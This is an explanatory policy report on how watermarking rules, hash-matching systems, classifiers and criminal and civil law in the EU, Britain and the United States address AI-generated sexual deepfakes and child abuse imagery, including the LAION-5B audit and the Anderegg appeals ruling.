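Even a mark that never failed would address only part of the harm. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on reducing the risks of synthetic content. Ding and Suresh used the report as an example of current thinking and argued that it is poorly suited to sexual images of adults.

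Much of the NIST report is about transparency, meaning ways to help people tell that content is synthetic. Transparency does little to reduce the harm from a sexual image that viewers already know is fake. Ding and Suresh cite research on public attitudes which found that people judged pornographic deepfakes no less wrong when a label said they were fictional. They cite it in response to a maker of such images, whom they quote as thinking that women could avoid any damage by explaining that the picture wasn't real.

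They also object that NIST's proposals for adult images assume a respectable developer and a badly behaved user. Blocking certain words in prompts makes sense for a large company's image generator, but many nudify tools take only a photograph and no prompt, and their makers built them for abuse. Rules on marking have the same weakness, since they rely on the toolmaker to add the mark.

Ding and Suresh were writing partly about older face-swap programs, whose results often look fake. Current open models can produce pictures that a parent or employer might believe, and a label could reduce the added harm of that deception. Ding and Suresh accept that transparency may also help platforms moderate content and hold people to account.

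European officials also treat deception and illegality as separate questions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list deception, impersonation and fraud among the risks that marking is meant to reduce. Under the guidelines, a label does not affect whether an image is legal. In one of their examples, someone reports a labelled deepfake as possible CSAM, and the platform must judge it under criminal law as if it had no label.

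### What the marks are still good for

Marks may do more good on genuine photographs than on fakes, because a photographer who wants a picture to be trusted has a reason to keep its mark, while the maker of an abusive fake has a reason to remove it. *California Assembly Bill 853* requires makers of cameras and phones to let users add hidden provenance data to what they capture, starting with devices first produced for sale in the state in 2028. A signed original could help a victim show that someone had altered her holiday photograph. It would not help if the abuser's model had invented the whole scene, and for many years most genuine photographs will have no signature. A camera will also sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake.

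Marks can also help investigators trace careless users, who are unlikely to check what an app writes into the file. The EU code encourages signatories to record the name of the AI system, the company behind it and the time, and they may add the model's version number. These details identify the tool, so investigators can ask the company which account made the picture. The mark shouldn't name the user, because the guidelines warn providers against processing information about the creator for this purpose. If the user ran the model at home, there is no account to ask about, but a platform could use a mark trained into an adapter to work out which file to look for.

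Marks could also help the IWF's analysts sort large numbers of images. When an image looks like a photograph and they don't recognise the child, a valid mark would be a hint that AI made or altered it. Detection tools under the EU code may report how much of a picture AI has changed and where, which would help analysts tell an invented scene from an edited photograph of a real child. Analysts would still have to treat a mark as a lead to check, because a real photograph can acquire one.

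A content platform could combine a mark, which shows that AI was involved, with a nudity detector, which can pick out sexual content. It could sensibly give early review to marked sexual images with realistic faces, although it still wouldn't know whether the person shown was real or had consented to the image.

### The European marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-made. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. A separate EU ban on nudify systems took effect that same day, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Companies that break the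 marking rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

The Commission's non-binding guidelines apply the duty to mark output to open-source systems, but not to models that developers release as components for others to build on. Developers who publish only weights therefore have no marking duty, though the Commission encourages them to add marks anyway. A company that takes an existing system, trains it further and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system and must mark its output. The operator of a hosted app built on an open model would normally have the same duty, even if the app is free. Some releases will be hard to classify because a single download can contain both the weights and a program with menus for running them.

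The person who makes the image often has no duty under these rules. A separate part of Article 50 requires people who use AI professionally to label deepfakes, but private individuals are exempt. The guidelines apply this exemption even to someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and posts them on social media, though the posts may still be illegal under other laws.

The code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out one way to comply. Signatories normally apply both signed metadata and an invisible watermark to pictures and video. IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice June 2026* (2026) finds that only C2PA meets the code's description of the metadata, so signatories will in practice use C2PA. Marks must withstand recompression, cropping and attempts at removal, according to a law firm's summary, Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice*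 (2026). By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it possible to check for a watermark without trying every company's detector in turn.

The final code is less demanding of open-weight developers than the first draft. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft suggested that open-weight models should carry marks encoded in their weights during training. The final code only encourages developers to add model-level watermarks, although this was the measure most likely to reach home users. Signatories must usually forbid users to remove metadata marks, but for models under open-source licences a note in the documentation is enough.

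The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories, updated on 18 November, includes Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux, the base for many of the models of real people on Civitai. The list does not include Stability AI or Alibaba, which make Stable Diffusion and Wan, the two families with the most sexual derivatives on record. Tencent, Hugging Face and Civitai are also absent. Stability AI and Alibaba must still obey Article 50(2) for any system they provide in the EU, but they have to show in their own way that they comply.

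Outsiders will find it hard to tell how well these measures work. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that Article 50 requires neither a shared test nor an independent audit, and lets companies control the interfaces people use to detect their marks. A provider can therefore comply without anyone else measuring how many of its marks survive a week on social media.

### California's rules for licensees and hosts

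California's AI Transparency Act also applies to companies that pass models on. Since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), generative AI services with more than a million monthly visitors or users have had to put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio. They must also offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. A developer whose users run its model at home might not reach the threshold, because they never visit a service that could count them.

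The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* makes covered providers require their licensees, by contract, to keep the system able to add disclosures. A provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed this ability, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This rule makes sense when a business uses a model through the provider's servers, because the provider can cut off access. Downloaded weights still run on the user's computer after the licence is revoked, and the provider will rarely know who altered them. TechInformed reports that public lawyers can seek a court order against a licensee who keeps using the system, but they would have to identify that licensee first.

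From 1 January 2027 the Act will also apply to model hosts. LexBlog describes a host as a website or app that offers the source code or weights of a generative AI system for download by people in California, which seems to fit both Hugging Face and Civitai. A host must not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). Hosts have no such duty under the EU's marking rules.

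How much this changes depends on questions that courts and regulators haven't settled. Under a strict reading, hosts would have to remove most of the image models they offer, because a file of weights doesn't write metadata and few open image models have a watermark trained in. Under a looser reading, a model would comply if the software released with it adds the disclosures, although home users could still run the model without that software. It is also unclear whether an adapter, which does nothing without a base model, counts as a system.

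The word "knowingly" gives hosts a reason not to test the models they offer. A host that never tests them can argue that it didn't know which ones produce unmarked images, at least until a watchdog or a state lawyer sends it a list of those models.

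## What can hash-matching stop when each generated image is new?

Hash-matching works even if the maker of an image left no mark on it. It can stop people reposting an image once someone has reported it, but a newly generated image has no hash on any list to match.

### How a perceptual hash compares two pictures

PDQ, a perceptual hash developed at Facebook, reduces a picture to 256 bits. It first shrinks the picture by averaging small blocks of it, which discards fine detail. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which measures how strongly the picture contains each of a set of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to finer ones. PDQ keeps a 16-by-16 grid of these measurements. Each bit is 1 if its measurement is above the grid's median, and 0 otherwise. The bits therefore record the broad layout of light and dark, which resizing and compression barely change.

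To compare two pictures, the program counts the bits that differ between their hashes. The PDQ specification, as quoted in the software catalogue pkg.go.dev, recommends treating 31 or fewer differences as a match. It also recommends discarding hashes of very plain pictures, because such hashes are unreliable.

Suppose a platform has listed one fake nude of a woman. The table uses illustrative figures for four later uploads.

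| Upload | Bits that differ from the listed hash | Perceptual match? | Cryptographic match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Resized copy | 10 | Yes | No |
| New fake of the same woman | about 120 | No | No |
| Unrelated picture | about 128 | No | No |

The 128 is what chance would give, because two random bits differ half the time. If every bit behaved like a coin toss, the chance that an unrelated picture came within 31 bits would be

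P = Σₖ₌₀³¹ C(256, k) / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻³⁷.

PDQ measures a picture's layout and doesn't recognise the woman in it. Real pictures often share a layout, such as a face in the centre, so false matches are more common than the coin-toss estimate suggests. A platform can't catch the new fake by loosening the threshold, because at 120 bits about one in six unrelated pictures would match too, even by that estimate.

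A nudified photograph might resemble the clothed original closely enough to match its hash. But platforms can't list the original as an abusive image, because they would then block an ordinary photograph.

How much matching helps depends on how often people repost the same picture. Let r be the number of times people try to post it, k the number of posts before its hash reaches the list, and c the share of later attempts made on services that check the list. If matching never fails, the share of posts it blocks is

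c(r − k) / r.

If people try to post the same image ten times, the image is added to a hash list after the first attempt, and half of the later attempts are on services that check the list, then matching blocks 45% of the attempts. If a hobbyist makes a picture for one person who posts it once, matching blocks nothing, because the picture is not yet on the list.

Hash-matching can block the first post of an image only if someone has already added the image's hash to the list. A victim may be able to arrange this if, for example, a blackmailer sends her a copy as a threat, but victims of generated images often get no such warning.

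### Who can add an image to the lists

Hash-matching for child abuse images normally begins with a trained person, and the IWF's assessors view each image before its hash goes on the charity's list. By the end of 2025 the list held 3,224,085 hashes, about 175,000 of them for videos, and 54 member organisations subscribed to it, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. The IWF also exchanges hashes with the British police's database of abuse images.

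Human checking keeps lawful pictures off the hash list but limits how fast the list can grow. The IWF added 317,101 newly identified images and videos in 2025, or about 870 a day. A home computer that produced one picture every ten seconds would make 8,640 a day. Most generated pictures may never reach the internet, but if they did, no charity could assess them all.

NCMEC, the American hotline, has its own hash lists, but companies have had trouble using them because their systems make hashes in different formats, which can't be compared with each other. Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes an industry project in which NCMEC and Thorn first rehashed more than 220,000 known videos for Google's and Meta's systems. By the end of 2025, the project had hashed more than 784,000 videos.

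Adults can use StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL created with Meta in 2021, according to the service's *Supporters* page. The victim's own phone or computer makes the hash, so she doesn't have to send the image to anyone. NCMEC's Take It Down service does the same for sexual images taken before the person was 18. (An American law about intimate images has the same name.)

| System | Who can start the process | Where software makes the hash | Who checks the image before listing |
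|---|---|---|---|
| IWF list | Analysts, police and members of the public | At the IWF | An IWF assessor |
| Report Remove | A child in the UK | At the IWF | An IWF assessor |
| Take It Down | A person shown in the image who was under 18 at the time | On that person's device | Nobody |
| StopNCII | An adult shown in the image | On that person's device | Nobody |

By November 2025 people had used StopNCII for 2 million images in over 785,000 cases, almost twice as many images as a year earlier, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). These figures count the images on the list and the people who asked for help, not the uploads that partner platforms blocked. A match doesn't always lead to removal, because each partner applies its own policies.

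Small companies use Image Intercept, a free tool, to check uploads against the IWF's list. The IWF's *How We Work With Companies* reports that the tool checked more than 12.5 million files in the second half of 2025 and found over 16,000 matches, about one in 780. Each match was a known image that a company could block without a moderator having to recognise it.

PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash from Microsoft, is another common way to detect known child abuse images. Microsoft runs a service that checks files for other organisations, and researchers have used it to apply hash-matching to generative AI.

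### How hashes exposed the images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, the collection used to train Stable Diffusion, is a list of billions of web addresses and captions. The pictures stay on other websites, so anyone training a model on the collection has to download them. In 2023 someone outside Stanford University told researchers there that the list seemed to link to abuse images and that nobody had acted on an earlier warning. David Thiel, who led the resulting audit, recalls in Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the rotten reality of AI training data* that work began around September.

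Most American institutions cannot legally view child abuse images, even to confirm what they are, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The Stanford team therefore sent the web addresses of suspicious pictures to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which checked the pictures against hashes of known material.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined this with three other methods. Cryptographic hashes found exact copies, a nearest-neighbour search looked for images whose numerical descriptions were close to those of suspected abuse images, and classifiers estimated what an image showed. Unlike the hashes, the search and the classifiers could find abuse images that nobody had listed.

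The audit found many hundreds of known abuse images and many new candidates that outside organisations then verified. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported the addresses to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection so the material could be taken down. Some of the material had come from mainstream social media and popular adult video sites.

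LAION, the German non-profit behind the collection, withdrew it and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It used hashes and web addresses from the IWF, the Canadian centre and others to remove 2,236 of the list's roughly 5.5 billion links. That is about four in every ten million, too few for anyone to find by browsing. Some of those links were probably already dead, so people could still download fewer abuse images than the count suggests. Organisations with an old copy of the collection could compare it with the new one and delete any links missing from the new version.

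The cleaned list had no effect on Stable Diffusion models already in circulation. Training on the pictures had adjusted the models' weights, and deleting a web address from the list doesn't reverse that.

It is also unclear how much the abuse images influenced the models. Stability AI said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Models were "trained directly" on abuse images, according to Stanford's summary, but finding an image in the LAION data doesn't prove that a particular developer's filter missed it.

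Hash-matching suits training data because developers gather many existing pictures from the web, including copies of known abuse images. Cleaning a collection once can also benefit every later model trained on it. Removing these images is worthwhile in itself because it keeps victims' images out of those models. However, a model can still combine learned concepts of children and adult nudity, so cleaning the data gives much weaker protection against newly generated images.

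### What Britain now expects for intimate images

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, at first recommended hash-matching only for child abuse material. In May 2026 it extended the recommendation to intimate images of adults, including explicit AI-generated deepfakes. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that platforms use a database at least as good as StopNCII's. The new measure took effect on 30 September.

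Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), pornography sites, file-sharing services and any service with more than 700,000 monthly British users should comply with the measure if they have a high risk of intimate image abuse. Large services should also comply if their risk is medium. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) contain a similar measure for large general search engines.

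A platform should check material it already hosts within a reasonable time, and new uploads before British users can see them or as soon as possible afterwards. When it learns of an abusive image whose hash isn't in its databases, it should take reasonable steps to have the hash added. This lowers k in the formula for reposts, and c rises as more services join.

The draft also deals with a weakness of StopNCII. Because nobody sees an image before its hash goes on the list, someone could list a lawful picture to get it removed. Ofcom therefore wants the platform to review the picture the first time an upload matches an unverified hash. If the platform trusts its system, it may remove later matches automatically, with people checking an appropriate proportion. The platform must also try to get a hash removed from the list if it finds the image wasn't abusive.

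Ofcom (2026) said in September that a company can use a method other than hash-matching if it proves that the method works equally well. It warned that a company that fails in its legal duties faces fines of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services by late October, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several were adopting StopNCII's system. Ofcom had also begun investigating the providers of two adult services, which it didn't name. It is too early to tell whether fewer people see these images.

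Several other services had blocked visitors from Britain. Blocking makes an image harder to see there, but people elsewhere can still view it, as can British users who disguise their location. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a committee asked whether internet providers would be encouraged to block intimate images hosted abroad, as they do with child abuse material.

In the EU, by contrast, the Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing general monitoring duties on platforms, as the lawyer Smith (2025) points out in *Ofcom’s proactive technology measures*. Platforms in the EU can still choose to use StopNCII. In the United States, the new 48-hour removal duty begins when a victim asks for it, so a platform can comply without checking uploads against a list of hashes.

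### Private messages and private computers

Ofcom's measure on intimate images covers only content that people share publicly. If the acquaintance sends the fake nude to a private group chat, the measure doesn't require the platform to look for it, even if the woman has already submitted the image's hash to StopNCII.

End-to-end encryption makes checking harder still. The sender's device scrambles the picture and only the recipients' devices can unscramble it, so the company carrying the message can't compute a useful hash. The sender's phone could check the picture before encrypting it, which engineers call client-side scanning. In *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments*, the IWF supports checks at the point of upload. Many security researchers object that scanning on the device defeats the purpose of encryption, because private messages are still inspected.

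Apple announced a client-side scanning system in 2021 and shelved it the following year after criticism (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Ofcom said in November 2026 that it had no power to regulate devices. It can, however, order a company to use accredited software to find child abuse material, including in private messages. By mid-November it had not announced any accredited tools.

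Files that stay on a private computer never pass through a content platform. Police can use hash lists to search a seized computer, but they need a reason to seize it. A site that ignores StopNCII can also keep showing an image that every partner has blocked.

### Classifiers for images nobody has listed

A classifier can flag a new image because it analyses the image's content instead of looking for a known copy. In November 2026 Ofcom recommended that certain services use such tools to find previously unidentified child abuse images. It also extended hash-matching for known child abuse images to more services, including pornography sites that host users' uploads.

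The measures are not yet in force. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026) told Parliament that its two Houses had 40 days to object and that the measures would take effect 21 days after Ofcom issued them. Martin expects that to be in February 2027. The duty to look for new abuse images will cover only what people share publicly.

Martin reports that Ofcom dropped a related plan for detecting fraud because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for child abuse images. The accuracy of these tools is hard to measure because a realistic test needs illegal pictures that few organisations are allowed to hold. The best tool that Creţu and colleagues tried for finding children in ordinary pictures often flagged pictures with no children in them, but that result can't be applied directly to tools trained on abuse images.

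Suppose new abuse images appeared at the same rate as Image Intercept's matches, or 16,000 in 12.5 million uploads. A classifier that caught 90% of them would find 14,400. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other images, it would add about 12,500 false alarms, and roughly half of its flags would be correct. At 1%, it would add about 125,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in ten would be correct. New abuse images are probably much rarer than this on an ordinary social network, so a larger share of the flags there would be wrong.

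Outsiders may not learn the real error rates soon. In May 2026, Ofcom advised the government on minimum accuracy standards for the accredited tools that companies can be ordered to use under a separate power. It favoured accreditation by audit and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The standards came into force in September.

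A classifier also intrudes on privacy more than a hash list does. Matching reveals only that a file resembles a listed one, whereas a classifier assesses every picture and may send a family's beach photograph, or an adult's lawful nude, to a stranger for review. Limiting the search to public posts reduces this intrusion. But mistakes become more serious under another of the November measures, which says platforms should permanently ban adults who share child abuse material, with some exceptions.

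For encrypted chats, Ofcom's guidance lets a platform judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms identified by the police. This doesn't require reading the messages, but the judgement affects every member. Ofcom acknowledged that this kind of enforcement "may interfere significantly with users' privacy".

Smith argues, in an article also published by the technology-law society SCL, that automated tools lack the context that often separates a lawful post from an unlawful one. This objection is stronger for images of adults than for images of children, because no classifier can tell whether a woman agreed to a picture. Someone who knows that she didn't still has to report the first copy before hash-matching can find others.

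## How far does the law reach people who make or share the images?

The law can punish people whom no platform stopped, but only if the police or the victim can identify them. Most countries now punish sharing a sexual deepfake, though far fewer punish making one and keeping it, which someone running an open-weight model at home can do unseen.

### Sexual images of adults

| Act | US federal law | England and Wales | Minimum rules in EU Directive 2024/1385 |
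|---|---|---|---|
| Making | No specific offence | Crime since February 2026, as is asking someone to make one | Crime only if the maker then makes it public |
| Possessing | No specific offence | Not covered by the new offence of making | Not covered |
| Threatening to share | Crime | Crime | Crime if meant to coerce the victim |
| Sharing | Crime to publish online | Crime, even with one person | Crime to make it public, if serious harm is likely |

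The main American law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on 19 May 2025. Its ban on "knowingly publishing" real or synthetic intimate images without consent took effect that day, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act*. AlgeriaTech's *A Unanimous Senate Vote* gives the maximum sentences as two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish a fake carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it depicts a minor. The Act does not make creating the images a crime, although AlgeriaTech says it does.

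For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that publishing it caused harm or was meant to. The fake must be good enough that a reasonable viewer couldn't tell it from a real picture, so a crude face-swap may fall outside the Act. State law may still apply, since almost every state has its own criminal laws on deepfakes.

The law in England and Wales goes further. Since January 2024 it has been a crime to share, or threaten to share, an intimate picture that merely appears to show someone, without that person's consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of making such a picture of an adult and of requesting one. Ministers hurried these into force on 6 February 2026, partly because of the Grok episode (TechYes, *Defiance act senate passage deepfakes grok*, 2026). An English user who posted a woman's photograph on the image board that Cui and colleagues studied, and asked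 for a fake, would now commit an offence even if nobody made one.

The EU directive sets a minimum that member states must write into national law by June 2027. It covers manipulated material that makes someone appear to be "engaged in sexually explicit activities", and requires the maximum sentence to be at least one year. A fake that shows the person naked but not in any sexual activity may therefore fall outside it. Member states can be stricter. France has punished sexual deepfakes since 2024, even if the maker shows one to only one other person.

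If the acquaintance of the woman with the holiday photograph makes the fake on his own computer and shows nobody, he has committed a crime in England but not under US federal law or the EU's minimum rules. If he sends it to a group chat of six friends, English law plainly covers that too. A small private chat may not count as "the public" under the EU directive, and American courts will have to decide whether sending the fake there counts as publishing.

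### The 48-hour removal duty

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also places duties on content platforms, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has enforced them since 19 May 2026. Platforms must give people a way to report intimate images shared without their consent. They must remove the image "and known identical copies" within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). A new fake of the same person isn't an identical copy, so that person has to find it and make another request.

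The Take It Down Act's removal duty covers social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming services, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. Newsroom America reported that the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May. The agency has promised to enforce the law "vigorously", according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. That September, the FTC explained in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) that victims can complain to it if a platform doesn't answer their request. The Act doesn't let victims sue the platform.

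Critics of the Act worry that people will use it to remove lawful pictures. Someone could report political satire, or an adult performer's own work, and the platform would have two days to decide. The requester must state in good faith that the picture was shared without consent, but the Act sets no specific penalty for lying. It also doesn't require the platform to hear from the person who posted the picture, and it protects platforms from liability when they remove lawful material in good faith. American copyright law, by contrast, lets the uploader contest a removal and sue over a knowingly false claim.

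A platform that cared only about money would remove a picture whenever

q × e × 53,088 > v,

where q is the chance that the request is genuine, e is the chance that the FTC would penalise a wrongful refusal, and v is what the picture is worth to the platform in dollars. Suppose the picture is worth $5. If a penalty were certain, the platform would remove the picture even if only one request in 10,000 were genuine. If the FTC penalised one refusal in a thousand, the platform would still remove it whenever q was above about 9%. So a large company that expects scrutiny has good reason to remove almost anything reported. A site abroad that earns its living from abusive images, and expects no penalty at all, has no reason to remove any of them.

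No one knows how often false requests succeed. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, grant or refuse, so there is no national total of genuine requests either. The FTC asks platforms to be ready to "demonstrate compliance" and suggests giving each request a tracking number (FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026)). Platforms that follow this advice will have these figures, and Congress could require them to publish a yearly count. Giving uploaders a right of reply after removal would also protect lawful pictures without making victims wait.

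### Suing the maker

Since 2022, Americans have had a federal right to sue someone who shares real intimate images of them without consent. The DEFIANCE Act would extend this right to deepfakes. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026, during the uproar over Grok (Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026)). The Senate had also passed a version in 2024, but it never became law.

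According to *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page on Semblen, a site that tracks politicians' positions, the bill would let a victim sue anyone who knowingly made the deepfake, shared it, asked for and received it, or kept it intending to share it. It would reach people who make the images at home, whom the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't cover. The victim would have to show that the defendant knew she hadn't consented or recklessly ignored whether she had. A label saying that the picture is fake would be no defence. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The victim could instead claim her actual losses and the defendant's profits. She would have ten years to sue from discovering the image, or from turning 18 if that came later.

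The House of Representatives still hadn't voted on the bill in early December. CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* that Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her are online, went to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote. Fight for the Future warns on its campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't act before it breaks up in December.

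Until then, victims of deepfakes depend mostly on state law. Even with the new right, a victim would need to know whom to sue, and the defendant would need to have money. The right would therefore be more useful against a former partner with a salary than against an anonymous hobbyist or a 15-year-old.

### Sexual images of children

The law on images of children is stricter. In England and Wales a realistic generated picture counts as a "pseudo-photograph", which the law treats much like a photograph. Making one carries up to ten years in prison and possessing one up to five, whether or not the child exists.

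A 2011 EU directive also covers realistic images of children who don't exist. But it lets member states exempt someone who makes such images solely for private use, provided that no real abuse material was used to make them and there is no risk that they will spread. The European Commission proposed a replacement for the directive in 2024.

American law depends much more on whether the picture shows a real child. It is a federal crime to turn an innocent photograph of a real child into a sexual one, or to possess the result. Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* reports that most of the federal AI cases known to its author by early 2025 were of this kind. In August 2026, a federal appeals court answered the harder question of how the law treats generated images of children who do not exist.

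### The Anderegg ruling

In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images. The sender had told the child that he made them with Stable Diffusion, according to the court's opinion in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026). Police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home in Wisconsin. Prosecutors allege that he modified the model on his laptop so that it could make sexual images, and used it to produce hundreds of realistic pictures of young children. According to a court filing quoted by The Independent, his devices held over 13,000 AI-generated images, though not all of them showed abuse.

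Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending such material to a child. They accept that the pictures in the charges show no real child. A trial judge dismissed the possession charge in February 2025 but kept the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal.

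The ruling rests on earlier Supreme Court decisions, which the full opinion sets out (Law.co, *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026). In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state can't punish a man for keeping obscene films at home, although it can ban their sale. "Obscene" is a narrow term for patently offensive sexual material that has no serious value and appeals to a prurient interest by community standards. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for pictures of real children, because making them involves abusing a child and a ban on possession shrinks the market. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a ban on computer-made pictures that only appeared to show minors, since no child had been harmed. That ban also covered pictures that weren't obscene, so in 2003 Congress passed one limited to obscene pictures. Anderegg was charged under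 the 2003 law.

| | Picture of a real child | Picture of an invented child |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene | Government may punish possession at home | Government may punish distribution but, in the Seventh Circuit, not mere possession at home |
| Not obscene | Government may punish possession at home | Protected speech |

The government first argued that *Stanley* didn't apply because the case involved interstate commerce, since Anderegg had downloaded the model over the internet and his computer had crossed state lines. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the charge still punished Anderegg for what he kept at home. They also rejected the argument that *Stanley* protects only obscene pictures of adults, because the decision was based on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

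The government then offered four reasons to treat images of invented children like images of real ones. Offenders could use the pictures to groom children, the pictures might make abuse seem normal, banning them would help shrink the market for real abuse images, and realistic fakes make it harder to prove that a picture shows a real child. The Supreme Court had rejected all four in 2002, and a lower court has to follow that ruling.

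The 2002 decision had left room for proof of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between such pictures and child abuse. The government mostly repeated its old arguments instead of offering new evidence. The judges looked at some research themselves and found it inconclusive. One official study reported that 43.9% of possession offenders had also engaged in aggravating conduct, but that doesn't show that the pictures caused it.

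Two of the three judges said they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court. They also suggested an argument the government hadn't made, that demand for generated images could increase demand for real ones to train on, because researchers have found real abuse images in AI training data. This argument seems weak for general models, since developers scraped those images from the web by accident. It is much stronger for adapters that offenders train on a particular victim. But pictures made with those adapters usually show an identifiable child, so the ruling wouldn't protect them anyway.

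### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling doesn't legalise generating abuse images. Anderegg still faces the charge of producing them, and the appeals court wasn't asked whether that charge is constitutional when someone makes a picture at home and shows nobody. Prosecutors in the three states can therefore charge the person who ran the model with production, and they can also charge someone who downloaded such a picture with receiving it. Anderegg argued that he had a right to produce obscene material at home as well as possess it, and a higher court may have to decide whether the right to possess it can exist without a right to produce it.

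When *Stanley* was decided, protecting the buyer at home hindered enforcement less, because somebody had to sell him the film and the police could go after the seller. With an open-weight model, the user can make the picture himself, and only a model with lawful uses crosses the internet. If production at home turned out to be protected too, the 2003 law would not reach a person who never shared anything and never used a real child's picture.

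The ruling may also make investigations harder. Police who suspect only that someone keeps invented images at home may struggle to justify a search. Prosecutors may have to prove that a realistic picture shows a real child, and the IWF's analysts can't always tell. Justice Clarence Thomas raised this possibility in 2002 and wrote that it might give the government a strong enough reason to ban some otherwise lawful images.

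The ruling binds only federal courts in the three states, and concerns only the facts alleged against Anderegg. State courts may decide differently. WTAQ, a local radio station, reported that a lawyer in Wisconsin has made the same argument about obscene material at home on behalf of a man charged under state law. The government had until 23 November to ask the Supreme Court to hear the Anderegg case, unless it won more time or first sought a rehearing. No request had been reported by early December. Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, want the law reconsidered. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the 2002 Court couldn't have imagined AI-generated abuse images on this scale. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, calls on the Supreme Court to clarify the rules.

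### Who gets caught

The largest known police operation against AI-generated CSAM began with a man whom Danish police arrested in November 2024 for running a website where people paid a small sum to see images he had made. His customers led investigators to others, and in February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced 25 arrests across 19 countries. By then, police had identified 273 suspects, about 9% of whom had been arrested, and had seized 173 devices.

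Other offenders have also been caught through their contact with other people. Anderegg allegedly sent his pictures to a child on Instagram. In Britain, Hugh Nelson made abuse images to order from photographs of real children and offered to make more for an undercover officer. A judge sentenced him to 18 years in October 2024, though the sentence also covered other serious offences, including encouraging the rape of children.

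Server-based tools and cloud storage can provide further evidence. According to Techdirt, police have arrested several people for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases after reports from X, the social network that hosts Grok. In *U.S. v. Blocker* (2026), the Seventh Circuit let prosecutors use abuse images that a storage company had found in a customer's files, because he had agreed to terms that allowed the company to check them, according to the Illinois State Bar Association. Such terms do not cover files kept only on a home computer.

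These cases leave out people who never share their images, but they suggest that the risk of arrest rises sharply once someone sells, sends or uploads them. The English offence of making an image will probably catch few people who keep the images to themselves. It can still help a woman whose partner's phone turns out to hold fakes of her, since she no longer has to prove that he shared them. It also makes clear to people who thought private fakes were harmless that making one is a crime.

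There are few figures for images of adults. The first conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act came in April 2026, according to Leodex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law*, eleven months after the ban took effect. One conviction is unlikely to deter many people, and criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters more than the length of the sentence. Even so, some users have a lot to lose. An office worker thinking of making a fake of a colleague may care more about his job and reputation than about the maximum sentence.

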